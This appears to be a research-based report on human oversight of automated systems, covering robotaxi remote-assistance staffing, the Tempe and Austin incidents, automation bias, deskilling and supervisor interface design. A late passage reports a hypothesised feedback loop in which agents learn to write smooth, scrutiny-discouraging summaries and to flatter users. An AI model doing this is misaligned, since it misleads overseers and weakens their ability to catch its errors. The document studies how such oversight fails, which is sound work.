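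The city's figures have weaknesses too. The city found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that its records were not designed for this purpose and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. It thinks the true number was higher, because staff were too busy to write everything down. Waymo knew of two cases in which police or firefighters had to move a car themselves, while the city documented at least four.

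Waymo's hotline for first responders also failed. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. San Francisco's 911 center was handling about 40 percent more calls than usual at the time. The hotline had already shown problems in June, when five calls during another emergency took 38 minutes and brought no effective response. An operator therefore has to plan staffing for its emergency line and its remote assistance together, because the same event is likely to overload both.

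Normally the cars resolve most of their requests before anyone answers, which partly clears a surge. At the dark signals, however, they were designed to wait for confirmation, so their requests stayed in the queue until someone answered, just as more were coming in.

Waymo also seems to have had less spare capacity than the illustrative example. Its cars crossed about 7,000 dark signals that day, an average of about 640 an hour over 11 hours. Even at three times that rate, with one request per signal, the example's capacity would have covered the extra load. Either the requests came in a much sharper burst, or each took longer than 30 seconds, or fewer people were available to answer them. An outsider can't tell which without the request rate and the handling times.

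The order in which staff answer requests can make a jam worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars had to move first. He speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could create spiraling delays, longer than a shortage of staff alone would cause. If ten cars are stuck behind one that is waiting for an answer, staff who take requests in order of arrival may answer all ten before they reach the car in front. It would be better to rank requests by how much each car is blocking, and to put any car in the way of an ambulance at the top.

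Waymo has since made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests. Reducing requests is the right priority, because no company can find and log in another 70 trained people within 15 minutes. But both changes apply only to dark signals. An earthquake or a mobile network failure would cause different problems for the cars, and in a network failure the requests might not reach anybody.

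A more general protection is to tie the number of cars on the road to the number of people free to help them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer cars available, brings in more staff or transfers sessions to another center. On December 20, Waymo suspended service almost an hour after requests surged, and the city's reports peaked after the suspension. Cars that stop taking passengers still have to drive back through the same dark intersections, so operators have to start cutting back while the queue of requests is short.

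### What the companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry is the fullest public source on remote staffing. His office reported the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on the companies' letters and later correspondence.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
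| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Only Waymo's letter gave the number of people on duty. It reported 70 staff for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person, though some of those vehicles will be charging or parked at any given time. A company has to employ many more people than it has on duty at once. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. That averages 42 hours a week, so filling one position around the clock takes four people, not counting cover for breaks or vacations. At that rate, 70 positions would need at least 280 people.

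The senator's office is concerned about delay, especially in the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's remote staff work and the delay is two-thirds longer than in Waymo's American centers. Waymo answers that distance along the network matters more than distance on a map, and that its two American sites have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The dispute seems to matter little for remote assistance, because the overseas centers add about 0.2 seconds to a round trip, while a backlog can add minutes.

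Delay matters much more if a person drives the car remotely. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that neither research nor any federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. At 10 miles per hour, the highest speed Tesla allows its remote staff, a car travels 1.3 meters in 300 milliseconds. Tesla gave no figure for its delay.

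A better question about location is what the staff know. Waymo requires its Philippine staff to hold a local driver's license and trains them on local road rules, but doesn't require a US license. The senator's office considers this an unnecessary risk. It cites a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information, but doesn't know whether that worker held a US license. A license is weak evidence that staff can answer queries from a car well. Testing them on recorded cases from the city where the car drives would provide better evidence, wherever they work.

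All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles ask for help. The senator's office argues that the public needs this rate to judge how autonomous the cars are, since companies promise to remove human error while relying on people the public doesn't see. Waymo said the raw number is "not material" to the performance of its driving software, because cars often ask when they could proceed anyway. It also called the details a trade secret. May Mobility said companies don't measure the rate in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead.

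The rate at which cars request help is a poor measure of driving skill. A cautious car that requests help too often may be safer than one that drives into a closed lane without asking, and a company that had to publish its rate might program its cars to ask less. Motional disclosed a more informative trend. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent, though these shares don't show how many interactions there were in total.

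Without the rate, though, nobody outside the company can calculate the offered load or judge whether one person is enough for 43 vehicles. If companies want to keep the rate secret for commercial reasons, they could instead publish how long requests waited in the busiest hour of each month. Those waiting times would reveal more about the risk to the public while disclosing less about the software.

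### Ratios and waiting times in the rules

Some rules set a ratio directly. In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that let fully autonomous taxis operate in approved areas with at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. Chinese companies have aimed for many more cars per person in remote assistance. Pony.ai said in 2025 that it was moving from one assistant for 20 cars to one for 30, although remote assistants and safety operators may not do the same job. Huang (2026), in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*, reported in July that a mandatory national safety standard for highly automated cars was still going through approval in China.

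Part 107, the basic American rule for small drones, forbids one person from flying several at once unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. Waivers have allowed very different numbers of drones. The inspection company Percepto obtained one in 2024 for up to 30 per operator. A drone on a planned flight around a fenced industrial site faces fewer unexpected events than a driverless taxi in city traffic, so supervising the same number of each can mean very different workloads.

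A ratio of people to machines is easy to inspect and makes sense if each person has to watch the machines continuously, but it is a poor fit for a service where people only respond to requests. At one person for three cars, the fleet in the illustrative example would need 1,000 people, who would be busy 5 percent of the time. A ratio also goes out of date as the software improves or the company starts operating on harder streets.

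According to Heavy Duty Trucking, an early draft of California's rules on remote staff would have required manufacturers to assess and describe a maximum number of vehicles. The January 2026 text (California DMV, 2026) instead requires companies to describe how they assign requests and how they decide how many people must be available at a given time. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies those requirements to commercial fleets. This approach lets companies match staffing to demand, but a company could describe its process accurately and still have too few people available in a blackout.

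Regulators can also limit how long callers wait, as they do for emergency services. The New York State 911 Board's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* require enough staff to answer 90 percent of wireless emergency calls within 10 seconds. California now has a similar rule for the hotlines that failed in San Francisco. Since July 1, 2026, companies must staff a dedicated emergency line so that somebody who knows the vehicle's situation answers within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Texas responded to robotaxis that blocked first responders by requiring licenses and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

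A rule about waiting times has to specify the period over which the company measures them. The fleet in the example makes over 52 million requests a year. If a five-hour blackout delayed 45,000 of them, fewer than 0.1 percent would be late, and the company would easily meet a yearly target of answering 90 percent on time. If it had to meet the same target every hour, it would miss it badly during the blackout.

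California's 30-second limit protects a dispatcher on the phone, but its rules for remote assistants don't limit how long a car may wait for an answer. Long waits won't necessarily show up in the state's new reports either. According to the California State Assembly paper, companies must report an "immobilization" only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. More than 1,500 of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco ended with the car driving on by itself, so they would not count, however long the car had blocked the street. The utilities commission does collect data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its quarterly reports, and SFMTA says the city still can't see how long each stop lasted or where it happened.

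## Know what supervisors miss: the evidence

Enough staff and a short queue will get a case to a person in time, but that person can still mishandle it. If no alert has gone off, the supervisor has to notice the problem. They then have to understand it, choose the right response and have the skill to carry it out. Psychologists have studied these steps since the 1940s, mostly with radar operators, pilots and drivers. Experiments on people who oversee software agents are much newer.

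### Noticing a rare signal

During the Second World War, British airmen who used radar to search for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. The air force asked Norman Mackworth, a psychologist, to find out why. He asked volunteers to watch a hand move around a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and report every double jump. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, reports that the volunteers' accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Later studies found the same pattern with many other tasks, and at least half of the loss usually came in the first 15 minutes.

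Vigilance is the ability to monitor a scene for rare but critical events, and psychologists call its decline over time the vigilance decrement. They disagree about whether tired observers become worse at telling a signal from the background or raise their threshold for reporting one. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews recent studies, which consistently find more cautious reporting and brief lapses of attention but give mixed evidence for a loss of sensitivity. An engineer four hours into a shift may therefore notice an odd log entry and dismiss it.

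Watching a dial is duller than most supervision, and the results for richer tasks conflict. In one series of experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, and their performance declined little or not at all, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, people who monitored three displays got worse from the first signal.

Supervisors can also miss an automated system's failure because the system usually handles problems itself. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this with 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The program corrected most of them, and the experimenters told participants to catch the rest.

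For one group, the program's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of these people and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The second group soon caught more than 80 percent of the faults that the program missed, while the first group's rate stayed low. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives averages of 82 percent for the second group and 33 percent for the first.

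The program caught about 72 of every 100 faults on average in both groups. At those detection rates, people and program together would catch about 95 of 100 when the program's reliability varied, but only 81 when it stayed constant. The psychologists call this effect automation-induced complacency, meaning that people check a system too little because it seems to be working.

In their 1993 journal article, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh report that the difference between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes. They also report that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, so competing work matters too. This is a problem for companies that ask an engineer to watch an agent while doing something else.

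### The test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal investigators' report, gives this sequence:

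| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Software detects the woman, about 350 feet ahead |
| 3.9 | Car comes out of a curve; the woman is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | Software determines that a crash is imminent, but holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | Operator looks up |
| 0.02 | Operator begins to steer |

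The software tracked the woman until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it couldn't predict her path. It gave no alert that would have made the operator look up.

Phone records show that the operator's account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance. The investigators ruled out fatigue, impairment and inexperience. They estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

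The operator broke Uber's phone ban by streaming a show, so her inattention was more deliberate than that in the gauge experiment. But she could look away for a third of the trip only because the car drove itself well enough. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 other operators who had broken the phone rule, although supervisors said they rarely reviewed the camera footage.

The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency and adds that better automation makes complacency more likely. The gauge experiment doesn't support the second claim, because people did equally badly with the more reliable program and the less reliable one. But even the more reliable program missed one fault in eight, so the experiment can't show what happens when failures are months apart.

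Uber had removed other protections. Five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one. It had also turned off the Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, to prevent the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. Uber had thus left emergency braking to a person who had little to do all evening, although Volvo's system would probably have done it better.

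### Understanding what is happening and taking over

A supervisor needs situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defines as perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), volunteers made route decisions for a simulated car journey with computer help ranging from none to full automation. The computer then failed, and they had to decide alone.

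After the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding for themselves. They could still report the basic facts but understood less well what those facts meant. A supervisor who knows the basic facts may therefore still be unprepared to take over. The loss of understanding was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people had kept some part in the decisions.

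In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people on a test track supervised a car that steered and braked almost perfectly for about half an hour. Then a stationary car or a large garbage bag appeared ahead, and the automation did not respond. Twenty-one of the drivers (28 percent) hit the object, although they were looking at it and reminders had kept their hands on the wheel. They seem to have expected the car to avoid it. The other 55 intervened in time, but a camera that monitors a driver's gaze could not have identified the drivers who would crash.

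*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or doing something else that required their eyes, and if they received only a visual request to take over or none at all. They were faster in urgent situations and if they had already practiced a take-over in the same experiment.

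The average take-over time is a poor planning figure because about half of drivers may need longer, and the studies with longer averages also found more variation between drivers. In the first section's example, a car at 65 miles per hour had about two seconds to begin braking. An average driver would be too late even in the driver's seat, with no network delay or queue. Take-over time also covers only the period until the person first steers, brakes or otherwise takes control, which may be well before they understand the situation.

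Automation can therefore improve ordinary performance while making failures harder to handle. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) examined this trade-off across 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better as long as it worked, but when it failed, they performed worse and had less situation awareness. These losses were most serious when the automation went beyond collecting and analyzing information to choosing the action.

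For the maintenance agent from the earlier sections, this boundary lies between reporting that a disk is nearly full and deciding which files to delete. Suppose letting the agent decide saves its engineers ten hours a month but makes them two hours slower to recover from a failure that happens once a year. Each year, the company gains 120 hours of work and loses two hours of recovery time. That is a good trade for an internal wiki, but probably not for a hospital's patient records, where two extra hours without access could injure someone.

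### Judging what the system proposes

A supervisor who has noticed a problem and has time to think can still defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct assessment.

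| Radiologist's experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced readers were right only 46 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong. That figure is imprecise because only five of the 27 readers were in that group. Radiologists also don't normally work with a system that is wrong in 30 percent of cases. Automation bias can reduce the benefit of a good system without eliminating it. In a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 29 percent more cancers than those without it.

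Whether a human check improves the result depends on how good the system already is. Let a be the share of cases that the system gets right, c the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and r the share of its correct answers that the supervisor wrongly changes. Then

**accuracy with a supervisor = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c**

The supervisor improves accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than ar. Suppose a supervisor corrects 40 percent of errors (c = 0.4) and wrongly changes 3 percent of correct answers (r = 0.03). If the system gets 800 of 1,000 cases right (a = 0.8), the supervisor corrects 80 errors and introduces 24, a net gain of 56 correct answers. If the system gets 950 right, the same supervisor corrects 20 errors and introduces about 28, so the company would get more right answers without the check.

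*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, which includes most supervision.

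But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and the mistakes supervisors face often do very different amounts of harm. An engineer who blocks 28 harmless deletions and stops 20 harmful ones has lowered the agent's accuracy but may have prevented serious damage. This argument for human review holds if the person's typical mistake is to be too cautious, but not when the person approves something the system would have been right to hold back.

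### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car came toward a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

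The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The remote agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so working outside the United States doesn't explain this mistake. It was daylight and the weather was clear. Time pressure doesn't seem to explain it either, because the car was stationary and could have waited for the children to board. The car had detected the bus, taken the safe action and sent the agent the right question. If the agent hadn't answered, the car might have stayed where it was.

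The investigation is still open, and the preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent was wrong. A still image could have caught the lights between flashes, although that wouldn't hide the stop arms. The agent could have taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was about to leave. Or it could have answered many similar questions about parked buses that morning and expected another "no". An investigator would need the screen recording and the response time to choose between these explanations.

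Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the remote agent's answer was no worse than their decisions. But a remote agent answers questions from many cars, so a misunderstanding about stop arms can affect more cars than one driver's mistake would.

Human error is probably not the only cause of Waymo's school bus violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six. Most of the incidents known to federal regulators happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update meant to prevent them. The regulators reviewing that update will have to separate the software's mistakes from those of remote staff, because making cars stop more reliably doesn't help if a person then tells them to proceed.

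Remote staff had a more suitable role in another case from January. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Novi called 911 and later guided the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. The car had braked by itself, so the agent did not have to act within seconds to prevent harm or interpret an ambiguous scene.

### People who oversee software agents

Experiments with software agents have found similar errors of judgment. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking a flight or making a payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much the users took part in each stage. Taking part in the execution helped when the plan was good, but people readily trusted plausible-looking plans that were wrong.

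A plausible plan is hard to check because the fault may be something it leaves out. If an agent proposes to compare fares, choose the cheapest and pay, every step looks sensible, but the user may not notice that none of them checks the baggage allowance.

Showing people an agent's work more clearly has had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants found its ordinary record of steps cumbersome to check. With a redesigned display, they found errors faster and were more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy hardly improved.

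The time saved helps someone who checks 50 runs a day, but the added confidence is a problem because users will tell an operator who surveys them that a new display works. Anthropic's test of approval fatigue avoided this problem because it used planted commands to measure what people caught instead of how they felt.

All of these studies used short sessions, and most participants had no responsibility for the systems involved. The studies give a reasonable picture of a new user on an ordinary day, but are much less informative about an engineer who has run the same agent for a year, knows how it usually behaves and will have to repair whatever it breaks.

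### Keeping the skill to intervene

A year of experience can also make a supervisor worse. Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including unusual situations they could not foresee. Handling these takes more skill than the operator needed before, but skill fades without practice, and the automation has taken over the routine work that used to provide that practice.

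She added that the first generation of supervisors may hide the problem. They learned the job by doing it manually, so they can still step in, but their successors will lack that experience. The most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may therefore require the most spending on training.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced it to point out possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

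A fall of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients, but the study doesn't prove that AI caused it. The researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not, so the patients may have differed. Doctors may also have been busier and had less time to look, since the study covered 1,382 examinations in the three months after AI was introduced, with and without AI, against 795 in the three months before. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

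Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They could have become used to waiting for the system to mark a growth and searched less actively when it was off. That habit might disappear after a few days of unaided work, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. The study didn't follow the doctors through a later period without AI, so it can't distinguish the two.

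Some skills also last better than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even though they rarely used these skills. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the computer's map and recognizing instrument failures. Those are the skills a supervisor most needs when automation goes wrong.

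Beginners risk never acquiring the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The group with AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant answered questions in a chat. An agent that writes and runs all the code could leave a beginner with even less practice, but the study did not test one.

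### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to software agents and extend it. They argue that agents produce more material than a person can review, which pushes people toward quick approval, and that long use weakens the critical thinking, awareness and expertise that good review needs. They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that developers should treat the mental demands on supervisors as no less important than the agent's capabilities.

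Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, and the support for its claims varies widely. Decades of experiments support the claims that people monitor reliable automation poorly and accept wrong suggestions. There is also some evidence that people lose skills or fail to develop them when AI does the work, but most of it is about using AI for a task rather than supervising an agent. A supervisor who regularly has to find and explain an agent's mistakes might even learn from doing so.

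The evidence about agents is thinner. It includes interviews and developers' accounts of finding it mind-numbing to review agents' work. Such accounts help identify problems but are a poor way to measure them. In a 2025 randomized trial by the research organization METR, 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterward believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. People who misjudge their speed by that much may misjudge their alertness too. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this doesn't show that they would be worse at spotting an agent's error.

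Mitchell and colleagues' most original claim is that training could reward agents for writing smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny, if developers use approvals as a sign of success and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly. Supervisors would then catch less, and their approvals would become even more misleading. Each step in this loop is plausible, and researchers have seen the related problem of models that learn to flatter their users. But Mitchell and colleagues present the whole loop as a potential risk and offer no measurements of it in a deployed agent.

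They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, which could be an early sign of adaptation or could mean that these users let the agent go further before they look. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to show the same people the same planted errors at the start and again after several months. The paper calls for more research on how supervisors' abilities change in real deployments.

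### How far the laboratory results apply

According to Langer and colleagues, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued at the 2025 expert seminar on oversight that many "new" problems in supervising AI are not very new. Complacency has appeared repeatedly in cockpits, cars and control rooms, which supports their argument. The percentages are less transferable than the general pattern, and could be too high or too low.

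Real supervisors may miss more than people in experiments because real failures are rarer. An experimenter who has a volunteer for an hour has to include several failures to measure anything. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. A robotaxi assistant or an engineer may go through thousands of cases before a dangerous one comes up. Participants in an experiment also expect something to happen, which is probably why the take-over times from simulators are somewhat shorter than real ones.

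On the other hand, a student watching gauges for an afternoon has little training and no stake in the result. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which several hundred practice trials made a detection task almost automatic, and performance then stayed steady for the whole session. Such practice works for signals that always look alike, such as a particular warning light, but is less likely to help with an agent's errors, which can look different every time.

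Trained crews regularly handle failures. In 2013, a joint working group of the US aviation regulator and industry reported that pilots had to manage an aircraft malfunction on about one in five of the ordinary airline flights observed. Almost all of these flights ended safely, so they don't appear in accident reports, from which people learn most of what they know about human error. But cockpit systems announce many malfunctions with a light or a message, and the two pilots have a checklist for most of them. The record is therefore good evidence that trained people respond well to a clear alert, but much weaker evidence that they notice a failure that triggers no alert.

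Researchers also disagree about whether experts suffer from the trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues found. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator and did not find the expected losses at higher levels of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test what happens when automation fails. If they are right, the question remains open for experts, and an organization with an experienced crew can't assume that training protects the crew or that results from students apply to it.

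## Design the supervisor's job

If an organization can't rely on training to prevent these errors, it has to change the supervisor's job: what the screen shows, how it presents questions, how long people work, and what happens to someone who stops the system. Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 such measures for software agents, but they give no effect sizes and present some as new proposals. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, cockpits, cancer screening and airport security.

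### Showing intentions, doubts and reasons

A supervisor who knows what a system is about to do should be less surprised when it does something wrong. Motional's letter to Senator Markey describes a display that shows the car's proposed plan, which the car sends with its request. The remote person approves the plan or suggests another. But people who see a plan first tend to judge that plan instead of the street.

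Displays can also show how sure the system is. *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs* (Helldin et al., 2013) tested this with 59 people in a driving simulator. Drivers who could see how well the car could drive itself took over faster when needed, although they had spent less time looking at the road. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found a smaller benefit in an office-style task, where people followed a model more when it reported high confidence but made no more accurate decisions. Neither display would help when the system is confident but wrong.

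Explanations are riskier because they can lead people to accept wrong recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports that explanations reduced overreliance in difficult mazes, where they made the answer much easier to check. The two results are compatible if people use an explanation to check an answer only when checking is easy. The maintenance agent's reason for its deletion, "Rows duplicate existing customers", gives the engineer nothing to check. The engineer could check the claim if the agent listed each row beside its supposed duplicate.

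Some displays that seem sensible don't help. People often miss things because they never look at them, so researchers tried showing searchers where they had already looked. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports essentially no benefit across six experiments. One version helped, but the effect disappeared in a near-exact repeat.

### Getting people to look before they answer

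Cognitive forcing means designing a screen so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in a study of 199 people. The designs made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. People using them followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may therefore choose a less effective one.

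Deciding first is the best-studied version with professionals. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the tool's were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong. Surprisingly, they took no longer overall.

Whether deciding first helps depends on how often the system is right. The system in the previous section gets 950 of 1,000 cases right. If deciding first leads the supervisor to correct 60 percent of the system's errors instead of 40 percent, 10 more cases end up right. If it also leads the supervisor to wrongly change 5 percent of the correct answers instead of 3 percent, 19 more end up wrong. Deciding first therefore suits decisions where a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal, such as deleting data or passing a school bus.

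### One request, two screens

The question that the Waymo car in Austin sent, as quoted by the NTSB, was really two questions: whether the vehicle was a school bus, and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean either, and it released the car in both cases. A similar request in the fictional robotaxi service might look like this:

```
Request from car 112
[one still image, front camera]

Is this a school bus with active signals?     [YES]   [NO]
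```

Here is a version that makes the assistant look first:

```
Car 112 is stopped. One car behind it. No emergency vehicle nearby.

[front camera, last 6 seconds, repeating]
[enlarged: roof lights]     [enlarged: stop arms]

Mark everything you can see:
  [ ] red lights flashing        [ ] stop arm out
  [ ] children near the road     [ ] none of these

If the supervisor selects WAIT, the car stays where it is and sends a new request in 15 seconds. If the supervisor selects PASS, the car drives past the bus. PASS is available only after the supervisor has selected "none of these".

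No answer within 20 seconds: WAIT
```

The times below are rough guesses, which an operator should replace by timing its own staff.

| Change | Error it should prevent | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Six-second loop instead of a still | Image taken between two flashes | 3 seconds |
| Enlarged lights and stop arms | Overlooking a small detail | 2 seconds |
| Marking what is visible | Answering from habit | 4 seconds |
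| Consequence of each answer | Not realizing that "no" sends the car forward | 1 second |
| WAIT as the default | Silence or doubt that releases the car | None for the assistant; 15 seconds or more for the car |

In the staffing example, using the longer screen for every request would raise the time per request from 30 to 40 seconds and utilization from 71 to 95 percent, and more than half of all requests would have to wait. Using it for only one request in 20 would add less than one person's work.

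The default also has to fit the situation. Waiting is cautious in front of a school bus but not in front of an ambulance or on trolley tracks. Nobody has tested this screen, and an assistant who sees 50 parked buses a day may learn to click "none of these" as automatically as "no".

### Planted test cases

People miss rare things partly because they are rare, so airports show screeners extra threats. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button on seeing something suspicious and immediately learns whether the item was planted. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied an airport where about 2.9 percent of images contained a planted item.

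The data cover 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who found more planted items also did better when testers carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. For each standard deviation increase in the planted-item score, the odds of catching the tester were almost 1.5 times as high. This is good evidence that the score measures a real ability. It doesn't show that planting items keeps screeners alert, because there was no comparison group that worked without planted items. The average score rose over the four years, but the screeners may have learned to recognise the images.

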